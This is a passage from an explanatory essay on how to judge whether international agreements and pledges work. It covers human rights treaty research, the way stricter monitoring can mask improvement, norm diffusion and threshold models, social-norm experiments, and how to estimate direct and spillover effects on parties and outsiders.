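An average effect near zero can also hide improvement in some countries. Beth Simmons, who had argued that the IMF's Article VIII constrained its signatories, turned to human rights treaties in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. According to Meyer's summary, she found that ratification can improve a country's practices where people have organized to demand their rights and courts are independent. A prisoner's lawyer can cite a treaty in court, but this helps only if the judge is free to rule against the government. *Justice Lost* (2007) cites earlier work in which Simmons found room for improvement in democratizing countries and Neumayer in countries that were already democratic.

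The article asks whether human rights law reforms the most repressive governments. Those governments are unlikely to tolerate independent courts or organized opposition, so Simmons's finding offers little hope for the people who live under them. A treaty could therefore have an effect elsewhere but do little for the people who most need it.

### When monitors look harder

Hathaway's concern about what outsiders know became the subject of a long dispute. Suppose a government commits 100 abuses in a year and monitors discover 20. The government then joins a treaty and lets inspectors in. The following year it commits only 60 abuses, but monitors discover 30. Its record looks worse because the number of discovered abuses rose by 50%, even though the actual number fell by 40%.

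*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that something similar happened worldwide. Scores that researchers derive from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International show almost no change over 35 years. Fariss thinks conduct improved while monitors became stricter. They looked harder for abuse and in more places, and they classified more acts as abuse. For example, government agents in Guatemala frequently made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty did not document this until 1976 because it had concentrated on political prisoners. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had previously classified as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future.

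Fariss built a statistical model to separate governments' conduct from monitors' strictness. He estimated each country's true level of repression, which nobody observes directly, from thirteen indicators. Eight came from the monitors' reports or similar documents. The other five recorded extreme events such as genocides and political executions. He used these five records, which researchers update when they learn more about the past, as a more stable baseline. One version of his model assumed that monitors had applied the same standard every year, while the other let the standard for the eight report-based indicators change.

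In the model with a changing standard, respect for human rights deteriorated until the late 1970s and then improved. This model also predicted the original indicators better, especially the records of extreme events.

Fariss then used each set of estimates to study the Convention against Torture. Ratifications increased over the same years that monitors became stricter, so ratification could appear to go with worse conduct even if it did not. Countries that had ratified did worse than others under the constant standard, as in earlier research, but better under the changing standard. The difference between the two results is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004), but the evidence that the second result is above zero is weaker (p < 0.098, short of the usual 0.05 threshold). *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (Fariss 2017) later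 reported that ratification of human rights treaties in general goes with greater respect for rights.

This does not prove the treaties caused the improvement. Fariss says governments that protect rights may be more likely to ratify, the torture convention may have helped, or both. It is also unclear how much of Hathaway's result the changing standard explains, because her models already included a general time trend, which would absorb some of a steady increase in strictness. Still, Fariss's work removes one reason to be confident that the treaties made matters worse.

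In a 2018 article, David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov disputed the upward trend in Fariss's human rights scores. According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, *Human Rights Scores Depend on Model Assumptions, Not Reality*, they replaced the data on common abuses such as torture with random numbers and still got the same improvement. When they gave every type of abuse equal influence, the improvement vanished. This suggests that the trend depends heavily on the records of mass killing, and mass killing could become rarer without any reduction in ordinary police torture. In the appendix to his reply, Fariss wrote that their critique contained many factual errors and provided little evidence against the idea of a changing standard.

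Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, tested part of Fariss's explanation. They trained computer models to learn how the reports' text corresponded to the scores, and found substantial evidence that the scores were biased over time. They also ran an experiment with the people who score the reports and found no sign that they had introduced the bias. By elimination, they attribute it to the organizations that monitor abuses and write the reports. This supports Fariss's claim that the standard changed, but does not show how much conduct improved or whether treaties contributed.

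When an agreement brings inspection or publicity, a rise in known breaches may mean that parties are behaving worse or that observers are finding breaches they used to miss. To tell these apart, an analyst needs a measure that doesn't depend on the same observers.

### The average treaty

Meyer's argument shows that critics can't infer failure from low compliance, but many treaties may have failed. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. They concluded that only treaties on trade and finance had consistently produced their intended effects.

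In York University's statement about the review, *Do international treaties actually work* (2022), Mathieu Poirier, co-director of the university's Global Strategy Lab, singles out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful associations, including worse human rights practices and more child labour. This finding is hard to interpret because almost every country has ratified the convention, so researchers have very few non-parties for comparison. The changes in reporting that Fariss describes may also distort the scores for human rights practices, though his argument does not obviously explain an increase in child labour.

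The review is stronger evidence of failure than a list of breaches, because it relies on studies that try to estimate what the treaties changed. It is a limited guide to treaties as a whole, because there are more than 250,000 of them and 82 studies can cover only a small and probably unrepresentative share. The review also includes only quantitative studies. *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties*, an evidence review on the UK government's website, says that large quantitative studies have broadly found little or no effect and that their methods are controversial, while case studies are usually more positive. Case studies can show how an activist used a treaty to win a particular fight, but researchers may choose cases where activists won.

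Hoffman and colleagues also find that, of the design features negotiators could change, only enforcement has some prospect of making treaties outside trade and finance more effective. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deep cooperation needs penalties. But Hoffman and colleagues find that treaties that do have effects achieve them by socializing states and changing norms, rather than through slower legal processes. If so, a treaty might affect conduct even without a means of punishing breaches.

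Researchers sometimes look for an agreement's effect by asking the people whose policies it was meant to change. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports interviews in four high-income countries four years after the code's adoption. Most interviewees said their countries had made no significant changes to policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. An earlier study, eleven months after adoption, had found much the same. People can be wrong about why a policy changed, and a norm may influence them without their noticing. Still, their answers are evidence about the code's effect that does not depend on assuming that poor compliance meant no effect.

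### Effects beyond the parties

Even an agreement that had no effect on its parties' conduct could have affected outsiders, as the testing pledge did in the example of the ten AI developers.

Hathaway suggests ways human rights treaties could work like this. When many governments adopt a treaty, they collectively express a view of what is acceptable. Even if their individual promises are insincere, this can create real expectations and influence a government that never ratified the treaty. The treaty may also encourage UN bodies to act more aggressively against abuses, and some of these bodies can take up abuses in any country.

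*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* makes a stronger claim, describing a "paradox of empty promises" in which governments often ratify treaties for show and continue as before, or even behave worse. Sociologists call this gap between policy and practice decoupling. At the same time, the treaties help make human rights legitimate around the world, and civil society groups use that legitimacy to improve governments' conduct. On this account, a researcher who looks only at what happened after each ratification will miss much of the treaties' benefit.

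The usual comparison between parties and outsiders underestimates a treaty's effect when the treaty also improves outsiders' behavior. If a treaty raises its parties' scores by 3 points and outsiders' scores by 2, the comparison shows an effect of only 1 point. If both groups improve equally, a researcher will find no difference and may conclude that the treaty had no effect.

But it is also easy to claim, without evidence, an effect that such a comparison cannot detect. Hathaway admits that her own data do not support her suggestion. If treaties had improved conduct everywhere, she would expect human rights scores to rise over time after allowing for other causes, and they did not rise consistently. Her test might have missed an effect on outsiders. Her data rarely go back to the years before countries could sign the treaties, when much of any change in expectations may have happened, and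 stricter monitoring could have hidden an improvement. These limitations are not evidence that there was an effect. Someone who defends a widely broken agreement by its influence on outsiders has to identify those outsiders and explain how the agreement influenced them.

### When a poor record does show failure

Low compliance is sometimes good evidence that an agreement has failed, most clearly when partial effort is worthless. Suppose the countries in agreement B are trying to save a lake whose fish will die unless pollution falls by at least 35%. Their average cut of 17.5% is still a large change in behaviour, but it does nothing to solve the problem, because all the fish die anyway. In the original example, by contrast, every ton of avoided emissions was worth something, so it made sense to add up the partial efforts.

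Compliance also has to be very high where a single breach can cause the harm. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests to avoid supplying someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that unregulated suppliers anywhere can become safe havens, so that biosecurity is "only as strong as its weakest link". If 50 suppliers each have an independent 98% chance of screening properly, the chance that at least one fails to do so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though 98% compliance would be excellent for an emissions treaty. The agreement may still help by making a dangerous buyer search longer and risk discovery, but the other 49 suppliers provide little protection if the buyer can easily find the careless one.

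Reactions to breaches are also informative. The American excuses for using land mines and the Soviet denials about the Krasnoyarsk radar suggest that both governments expected others to object. If most parties break a rule openly, offer no excuse and hear no criticism, they probably no longer agree that anyone should follow it. An observer has to check that the silence means indifference, because other governments may not have noticed the breach or may have complained privately to avoid a public quarrel.

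Finally, breaches can lead other parties to do less. If the countries that complied with agreement B see that most others have not, they may also decide to cut by only 10%. The average cut then falls to 10%, and the agreement's effect falls from 13.5 points to 6. If every country returns to the 4% it was going to cut anyway, the effect disappears. It could even become negative if some countries resent being cheated and abandon cuts they would have made without an agreement. This danger is greatest for agreements that rest on reciprocity, such as disarmament and trade treaties. For these, several early breaches are a warning even if the parties' average conduct is still better than it would have been without the agreement.

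## How norms spread through practice and imitation

A practice can spread from one organisation to another in several ways. Much of the research on these ways concerns governments, crowds and park visitors, so applying it to companies takes some care.

### Copying and common causes

Organisations that adopt the same practice may have influenced one another, which is diffusion, or reacted separately to the same event. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) discusses the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas when a shower begins. They are reacting to the rain rather than to each other, though Granovetter adds that some of them surely look around first. Similarly, after a factory explosion, a few chemical companies might introduce a new inspection out of fear, and others might then copy them.

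A rising adoption curve can't show whether a practice spread by diffusion or countries responded separately to a common cause. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett 2006), the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, reports that the share of countries that were democracies grew from under 30% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2000. The growth followed an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Researchers associate this shape with diffusion, but a common cause can also produce it if some governments react faster than others. For example, cheaper transport and communication made it more costly for every country to keep its economy closed.

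Simmons and her co-authors therefore start from the null hypothesis that each government decides independently, in response to its own conditions. To reject it, a researcher has to show that those conditions can't fully explain when governments act, and that the choices of particular competitors, neighbours or lenders help explain it.

### Four mechanisms

Simmons and her co-authors describe four mechanisms of diffusion among governments. The table adapts them to organisations in general.

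| Mechanism | Who moves first | What the follower observes | Why it adopts | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A powerful actor that wants others to adopt | A threat or a reward | Refusing would cost more | The powerful actor loses its leverage or its interest |
| Competition | A rival | Business moving to the rival, or likely to | It fears losing customers or investors | Customers and investors stop caring about the practice |
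| Learning | Anyone whose results others can see | How well the practice worked | It now believes that the practice works | Bad results, or another explanation for the good ones |
| Emulation | A respected peer, or experts who recommend the practice | Who has adopted, and what experts consider proper | It wants to belong among organisations it respects | The peers or experts change their minds or lose their standing |

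Coercion can be direct, as when a lender attaches conditions to a loan, or indirect, as when the United States and Canada formed a free trade area and Mexico had little choice but to open its own economy. To show coercion, a researcher has to identify the powerful actor, show that it favoured the policy and trace how it applied pressure. Coercion also requires that the weaker government would otherwise have refused, but some governments take loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want the conditions. *Policy Diffusion* separates coercion from the other mechanisms, in which policymakers respond to one another's decisions and nobody enforces adoption.

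Competition spreads practices mostly between equals. A bilateral investment treaty gives foreign investors better legal protection. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, which found that developing countries were much more likely to sign such treaties if their main competitors for trade and investment had already signed. The treaties can spread this way even if they don't attract investment, as long as governments think investors want them. But the expected benefit has to come soon, so a practice whose benefits are twenty years away is unlikely to spread through competition.

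Learning is a less reliable mechanism than it sounds because it depends on which results people look at. In the 1980s and 1990s, many rich countries cut public-sector jobs. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts had helped other economies and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped growth. Influential economists had already presented cuts as the solution, so governments learned mainly from evidence that matched their expectations.

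A government can emulate other countries without evidence that their policies work. Emulation is one explanation for why even abusive governments sign human rights treaties. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from learning, because a government that has no time to study every country will study the ones it already admires.

In a 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that lead organisations in the same field to resemble one another. Two of them, coercion and the imitation of others under uncertainty, largely overlap with the mechanisms above. The third comes from the professions. Engineers who trained at similar universities and belong to the same associations share ideas about how to do a job properly, and they take those ideas with them when they change employers. So a practice can reach a company through the people it hires, without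 any manager deciding to copy a rival.

How a practice spreads affects how long it is likely to last. Companies that adopted an inspection only because a bank required it may drop it once they have repaid the loan, while those that adopted it because they saw it prevent accidents have reason to keep it even after the agreement that first publicised it collapses.

### The life cycle of a norm

A practice can spread without becoming a norm, since people may do what others do without thinking anyone should. Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. They argue that people accept a norm for different reasons at each stage.

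In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm emerges when campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade others to accept a new standard. Their example is women's suffrage, which began as a demand for domestic change in a handful of countries. Domestic politics matters most at this stage. Once a critical mass of states has accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. More governments join, often without much pressure at home, because they want other governments to see them as legitimate. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop thinking of it as a choice; few politicians today, for example, feel any need to explain why women can vote.

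Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have accepted them. They add that some states' support matters more than others'. A norm against land mines, for example, needs the support of countries that make or use them. Many proposed norms never reach a tipping point, and the three stages don't help much in predicting which ones will.

### Ten firms waiting for one another

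Granovetter's model shows how a cascade can depend on a single member of a group. It applies when people choose between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, and their choice depends partly on how many others have already joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will.

Suppose ten firms, A to J, are deciding whether to adopt a new safety test. Firm A will adopt it even if nobody else does, so its threshold is 0. Firm B will adopt it once one other firm has, C once two others have, and so on up to J, which waits for all nine. When A adopts the test, B follows. Two firms have now adopted it, so C follows, and this continues until all ten use the test.

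Suppose B's threshold is 2 instead of 1. A still adopts the test, but B and C both wait for a second adopter. No other firm is willing to be the second, so adoption stops at A.

| Industry | Thresholds | Average threshold | Firms that adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Second | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

If *n* firms have adopted the test at one step, the number at the next step is the number of firms whose threshold is *n* or less. Starting from 0, the count in the first industry rises by one at each step until it reaches 10, while the count in the second rises to 1 and stays there.

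An observer who saw only the outcomes might call the first industry responsible and the second reckless, although they differ only in one firm's threshold. Granovetter thinks such a small difference may explain why the same family planning programme can succeed in one area and fail in another where people have nearly identical preferences. Macy and Evtushenko, who later revised threshold models, credit him with shifting attention from a group's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed within the group.

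The result doesn't depend on the thresholds being evenly spaced. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to roughly 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just above that point, the number jumps to nearly 100.

Chance alone can also lead similar industries to different outcomes. Suppose that each of the ten firms is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 9. Nobody starts if no firm has a threshold of 0, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Only one firm adopts if exactly one has a threshold of 0 and none has a threshold of 1, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about 13%. So about 48% of such industries would end up with at most one adopter.

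How far a practice spreads is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the agreement behind it. Suppose firms in both industries sign the same pledge to use the test. In the first industry, the pledge has no effect because all ten firms were going to adopt the test anyway. In the second, four firms other than A sign the pledge and only one keeps it. Compliance is 25% at first, but B and C were waiting for a second adopter, and soon all ten firms use the test. The pledge led nine of them to adopt it.

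An agreement might start such a chain even if every signatory was already doing what it requires. Only visible adoption counts toward a threshold, and Granovetter notes that people may hide a new practice when they think few others share it. If two firms have been using the test in secret, a pledge that makes their use public could persuade a third to adopt it.

The threshold model is better at explaining past results than at predicting new ones, because thresholds are hard to measure before people act. David Dozier tested it on records of when women in 23 Korean villages began using family planning. He used 18 villages to learn how women's thresholds varied with their circumstances, then tried to predict what happened in the other five. The model did much better than standard methods when those circumstances explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained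 less. But researchers could not have measured some of the circumstances before the women decided, so his best results are not true forecasts.

### How large a minority has to be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority can overturn a convention that everyone else follows. The researchers recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly matched players saw the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for the person. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players didn't know who their partners were or how many people were in the group. Every group quickly settled on a single name.

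The researchers then added confederates, players under their control who typed the same new name every time. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the players, and all five groups kept the old name. On average, only 6% of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the players, and most of the ordinary players switched. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

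The researchers do not expect the tipping point to be 25% everywhere. In their computer model, people use whichever name they have heard most often in the interactions they remember. If they remember their last 12, the tipping point in a large population is about 24%, and if they remember their last 100, it rises to 40%. If they like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough.

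The players in the experiment had no reason to care which name won, as long as they matched their partners, so the result is a better guide to practices that firms mainly want to have in common, such as a shared format for reporting software flaws. A firm deciding whether to pay for a safety test may do best if its rivals pay and it doesn't. That resembles the prisoner's dilemma in Downs and colleagues' trade model more than a choice of which side of the road to drive on. The result may not show whether two firms in an industry of a dozen (17%), or three (25%), could get the rest to adopt such a test.

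The confederates also never gave up, because the researchers controlled them, while a real firm may abandon a practice that loses customers. Firms know their rivals and watch the largest ones most closely, whereas the players met at random and could not tell one another apart. Even within the model, chance matters more in small groups and over short periods, and the tipping point can fall between about 20% and 30%. So one more firm might make a large difference in a small industry, but there is no good reason to expect it to be the third of twelve.

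### What others do and what others approve of

The players in the experiment only had to guess what their partners would do, but norms also involve beliefs about what other people think is right. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls beliefs about what others do empirical expectations, and beliefs about what others think one ought to do normative expectations. In her account, a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it provided they hold both kinds of expectation.

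What people do can conflict with what they approve of. An employee may know that her colleagues disapprove of padding expense claims and also know that most of them do it. In an experiment that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao reported in 2009, people decided how much money to share with a stranger. When they received conflicting information about what others had done and what others thought right, they tended to follow what others had done.

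People may not notice this influence. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents' beliefs about how much other people saved predicted their own behaviour better than their other relevant beliefs did, yet respondents rated their beliefs about other people as the least important in their decisions. Managers who say they adopted a practice on its merits may likewise have copied a competitor without realising it.

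*Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) examined how such beliefs affect the theft of fossilised wood at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona. The park complained on its signs that visitors stole 14 tons a year. The researchers suspected that these signs backfired by showing visitors how common theft was. Over five weeks, during which 2,655 people visited, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and rotated four different signs at the entrances.

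| Message on the sign | Pieces placed | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood | 300 | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 1.67% |

Visitors stole wood at a higher rate when the sign described many thefts than under the other three signs combined, where the rate was 4.00%. These rates are based on few stolen pieces, 19 under the sign describing many thefts and 15, 16 and 5 under the others. The statistical tests also treat each piece as a separate observation, though one visitor may have taken several. The difference between the two signs that described past visitors was not statistically significant.

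The 2006 article doesn't compare the sign about past thefts with no sign, so it doesn't establish whether the sign raised theft. Isegoria's blog post *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* quotes a passage that puts theft without a sign at 2.92%, which would mean that the sign nearly tripled it. But in a similar study in California, a sign about past misbehaviour reduced it. According to Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, 30.9% of hikers in Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks left the trail when there was no sign, 18.7% when a sign mentioned that many past visitors had done so, and 5% when a sign simply asked them not to. In both studies, a direct request worked better than a complaint about how many people misbehave.

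Publicising breaches of an agreement creates a similar problem. When a company reads that most signatories missed a deadline, it learns that somebody disapproves, but also that missing the deadline is normal. Even companies that met it may relax. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) look back on a field experiment in which they told households how much energy their neighbours used. Households that had been using less than average increased their consumption, unless the researchers added a message of approval.

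Publicising good conduct may work better where such conduct is common. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) found that hotel guests were more likely to reuse their towels if a sign told them that most guests did so than if it only asked them to protect the environment. The sign worked best when it referred to guests who had stayed in the same room. A company might similarly be most influenced by its closest competitors. But an honest auditor can't report that most signatories comply when most don't, and keeping breaches secret would harm anyone who relies on the agreement.

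All these experiments concern individuals making small decisions. Companies also have to worry about how customers and regulators will react to bad publicity, so the experiments don't show that auditors should stop publishing breaches. But the results are a reason for auditors to check what happens after they publish, to state clearly that breaches are unacceptable, and to name the companies that comply.

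### Adopting a policy without the practice

Imitators can copy only what they can see, and a written policy is easier to see than daily work. In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as a safety department or a written plan, because others regard them as the mark of a proper organisation. If the structure gets in the way of the work, managers may keep it for show and let employees carry on as before, a practice known as decoupling. Managers also avoid inspecting the work too closely, because an inspection might reveal that it doesn't match the formal structure.

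Decoupling need not be dishonest. Simmons and colleagues cite research by David Strang and Patricia Chang on international labour treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified these treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Developing countries signed even though they lacked the money to carry out the treaties, and Simmons and colleagues think this may reflect the strength of the new norm more than bad faith.

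A practice that spreads by emulation is especially likely to end up existing only on paper, because followers want the approval that comes with adopting it and may get that approval just by publishing a policy. A count of published policies can therefore greatly overstate how far a practice has spread. Learning reduces this risk somewhat, because followers look at the practice's results.

A company's policy can influence other firms even if the company doesn't follow it. Suppose firm B, in the first industry of ten firms, publishes a policy but never uses the test. If C believes B, it adopts the test, the chain continues, and nine firms end up testing. If C can tell that B isn't testing, adoption stops at A. Such a policy may also change the company that wrote it. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how advocates with little support at home use international norms to strengthen their position,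 and an employee who wants more testing could use her company's published policy in the same way.

### The spread of bad practice

These mechanisms do not favour good practices over bad ones. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms of racial superiority were once powerful because their supporters considered them right. Competition can start a race to the bottom, in which governments cut taxes or weaken regulation to attract business from one another, although Simmons and colleagues found "decidedly mixed" evidence that competition reduces social spending.

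Learning from others can mislead a whole group if people trust one another's choices more than their own information. Suppose ten firms in turn try a new safety tool that doesn't work. By luck, the first two get good results and adopt it. The third gets a bad result, but assumes the other two had good reasons and adopts the tool as well. Later firms see three adopters and don't know about the bad result. All ten may come to rely on the tool because of two misleading trials.

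People can join in conduct that most of them privately oppose. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither thought it was right to commit crimes nor particularly wanted to. Each joined in because he would have lost status by refusing, and none could admit his doubts to the others.

A good practice can also disappear the same way it spread. Suppose all ten firms in the first industry have adopted the safety test, and each will drop it if the number of other firms using it falls below its threshold. If J, the last to adopt the test, drops it, the other nine keep using it. But if A drops it for good, J sees only eight other firms using it and drops it too. Then I sees only seven, and so on until nobody uses the test. In either case, if all ten had signed a pledge to use the test, compliance would at first fall from 100% to 90%.

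## Measuring effects on parties and on outsiders

In the example of the ten AI developers, two of the four signatories tested their models, and so did three of the six outsiders. Half of each group tested, so an analyst who compared the groups would conclude that the pledge had done nothing, even though three companies tested because of it. The comparison is misleading because it uses outsiders to show what would have happened without the pledge, when the pledge had also changed the outsiders' behavior.

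Screening can distort a comparison of parties and outsiders because the states that join a treaty may already differ from those that don't. If states joined by lottery, the two groups would be alike at the start, which would remove this distortion. But the parties could still influence the outsiders afterwards, so the comparison could still mislead.

### Four effects

Vaccine researchers have long dealt with this problem. When many people in a town take a vaccine, their unvaccinated neighbours may also catch the disease less often, because fewer people can infect them. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. In a 2008 article, the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran showed how to estimate four effects under interference.

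*Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) uses two populations to illustrate four effects. Some people in population A take the vaccine, and nobody in population B does. The direct effect is the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people within A. The indirect effect, or spillover, is the difference between unvaccinated people in A and people in B. The total effect is the difference between vaccinated people in A and people in B, and the overall effect is the difference between everyone in A and everyone in B.

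For an agreement, A is the field with the agreement in place and B is the same field without it. Let *P* be the average harm that parties cause in A, *O* the average harm that outsiders cause in A, and *N* the average harm that all organisations would cause in B. Let *s* be the share of organisations that are parties.

| Effect | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | *P* − *O* | The difference that joining makes once the agreement exists |
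| Indirect (spillover) | *O* − *N* | What the agreement does to an organisation that stays out |
| Total | *P* − *N* | What the agreement does to an organisation that joins |
| Overall | *sP* + (1 − *s*)*O* − *N* | What the agreement does to the field on average |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The formulas assume that parties and outsiders would have behaved alike without the agreement, so *N* applies to both. Under that assumption, the usual comparison between parties and outsiders measures the direct effect. However, people who ask whether an agreement worked usually want to know the overall effect.

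Liu, Hudgens and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Observational Studies with Partial Interference*, define the effects for any two levels of coverage. They write μ₁(*α*) and μ₀(*α*) for the average outcomes with and without treatment when each person has probability *α* of receiving it. The direct effect at that coverage is μ₁(*α*) − μ₀(*α*), and the indirect effect of raising coverage from *α* to *α′* is μ₀(*α′*) − μ₀(*α*). This version suits a sponsor who has eight signatories and wants to know how four more would affect the companies that still stay out.

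### When outsiders copy and when they take the business

Suppose every organisation would score 80 on an index of harm if there were no agreement, and half of them join one. In one case, the parties fall to 60, and outsiders copy them and fall to 60 too. In the other, the parties again fall to 60, but some of the harmful activity moves to outsiders, who rise to 90.

| | Outsiders copy | Activity moves to outsiders |
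|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the agreement | 80 | 80 |
| Parties, with the agreement | 60 | 60 |
| Outsiders, with the agreement | 60 | 90 |
| Direct effect (the usual comparison) | 0 | −30 |
| Indirect effect | −20 | +10 |
| Total effect | −20 | −20 |
| Overall effect | −20 | −5 |

The parties behave identically in both cases, so an audit of their compliance would find no difference. The usual comparison ranks the cases in the wrong order. It shows no effect in the case where the agreement reduced harm by 20 points across the field, and a 30-point reduction in the case where the true reduction was 5 points.

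Environmental economists call the movement of harmful activity to outsiders leakage. Here the parties cut harm by 20 points each and an equal number of outsiders add 10 points each, so leakage offsets half of the reduction. Leakage can happen because customers switch to a supplier that hasn't joined, but outsiders can also cause more harm without gaining customers. Robert Franzese and Jude Hays, in a newsletter of the International Political Science Association's Committee on Concepts & Methods (2008), explain that when one country's policy benefits others, they have an incentive to free-ride. If an upstream country cleans a shared river, for example, its neighbour may feel less need to treat its own sewage.

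The overall effect in the leakage case also depends on how many organisations join. If parties always cause 60 and outsiders always cause 90, the effect is 60*s* + 90(1 − *s*) − 80, or 10 − 30*s*. The effect is zero if a third of the field joins, and if only a quarter joins, the agreement raises average harm by 2.5 points. But with fewer parties, less business would probably move to outsiders, and more outsiders would share it. If half of what the parties cut always leaks, an agreement that covers a quarter of the field reduces average harm by 2.5 points. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) makes a related point about experiments, that the overall effect has a definite value only for a given way of assigning treatment. An analyst who reports that an agreement reduced harm by 5 points should therefore add that half the field had joined, and be careful about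 predicting what would happen if more did.

All of this assumes that *N* is known. Halloran recommends including several populations in a vaccine study to account for variation between them. Liu and colleagues, analysing cholera vaccination in Bangladesh, assume that people in different groups do not affect one another, which is reasonable if the groups live far enough apart. But a worldwide agreement leaves no unaffected population for comparison. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) shows that a single randomised experiment can be enough to estimate average direct and indirect effects, but nobody assigns companies to pledges at random. An analyst usually has to start with a change among outsiders and work out whether the parties caused it.

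### Why similar behaviour does not prove diffusion

It is easier to show that countries behave similarly than to explain why. In *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, Gilardi (2012) looks at the share of a worker's former wage that unemployment benefits replaced in 18 rich countries. The standard deviation fell from 19.1 points in 1980 to 12.8 in 2000, so the countries had become more alike. They may have copied one another, or similar budget problems may have pushed them towards similar benefits.

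A budget problem that many countries face at once is a common shock. Suppose countries that trade heavily with one another tend to sign the same economic treaty. They may face similar conditions, or each may sign because its partners did. Franzese and Hays add a third possibility, that the treaty increased trade between countries that had already signed. These explanations produce much the same pattern, and a statistical model that measures one of them badly will tend to overestimate the others. A researcher with poor data on common shocks is therefore likely to overestimate diffusion.

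Galton's problem concerns how many separate pieces of evidence a researcher has. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton objected that several societies might have taken a custom from the same source and so would count as only one observation. Suppose a researcher finds that twelve large chemical firms have written safety plans and twelve small ones have none, and concludes that size leads firms to write plans. If eleven of the large firms copied the twelfth, whose manager they met at a club for large firms, the researcher has observed only one independent decision to write a plan.

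The economist Charles Manski (2006) argues in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that watching members of a group behave alike cannot by itself show whether they influence one another. He named this the reflection problem, after a person moving in front of a mirror. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

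Suppose every firm in an industry spends 60 hours testing each product. Each might spend 60 hours whatever the others did. Or each might spend 30 hours for its own reasons, plus half an hour for every hour the others spend on average, which also comes to 30 + (½ × 60) = 60. Observing more such firms would not show which explanation is right, because both predict 60 hours. But the effect of an agreement would differ. If it gave every firm its own reason to test for 10 more hours, the average would rise to 70 hours without mutual influence and to 80 with it, because each firm would also respond to the increase at the others.

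### Methods for detecting diffusion

To get past the reflection problem, a researcher needs information about who could have influenced whom, and when. Event-history models use both. They estimate the chance *h* that an organisation which has not yet adopted a practice will adopt it in a given year. A simple version is:

log(*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b* × (the organisation's own conditions) + *c* × (its exposure to earlier adopters)

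Exposure might be the share of an organisation's competitors that had adopted the practice by the previous year. If *c* is above zero, organisations with more exposure are more likely to adopt than others in similar conditions. The method needs accurate dates, a good number of adoptions and data on the other reasons to adopt. A researcher can add a separate term for each year to account for shocks that affect all organisations equally, but exposure must then differ between organisations within the same year. If every company watches every other company, their exposure is nearly identical, and the researcher can't separate its effect from that of anything else that happened that year.

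Some researchers study pairs of organisations instead. Gilardi describes work by Craig Volden on a US children's health insurance programme. Comparing states in pairs, Volden found that a state was more likely to adopt another's policy if the other had succeeded in insuring more poor children. This is evidence of learning, which a count of adopters would not have shown. But using pairs can make a sample look larger than it is, since twenty organisations form 380 ordered pairs.

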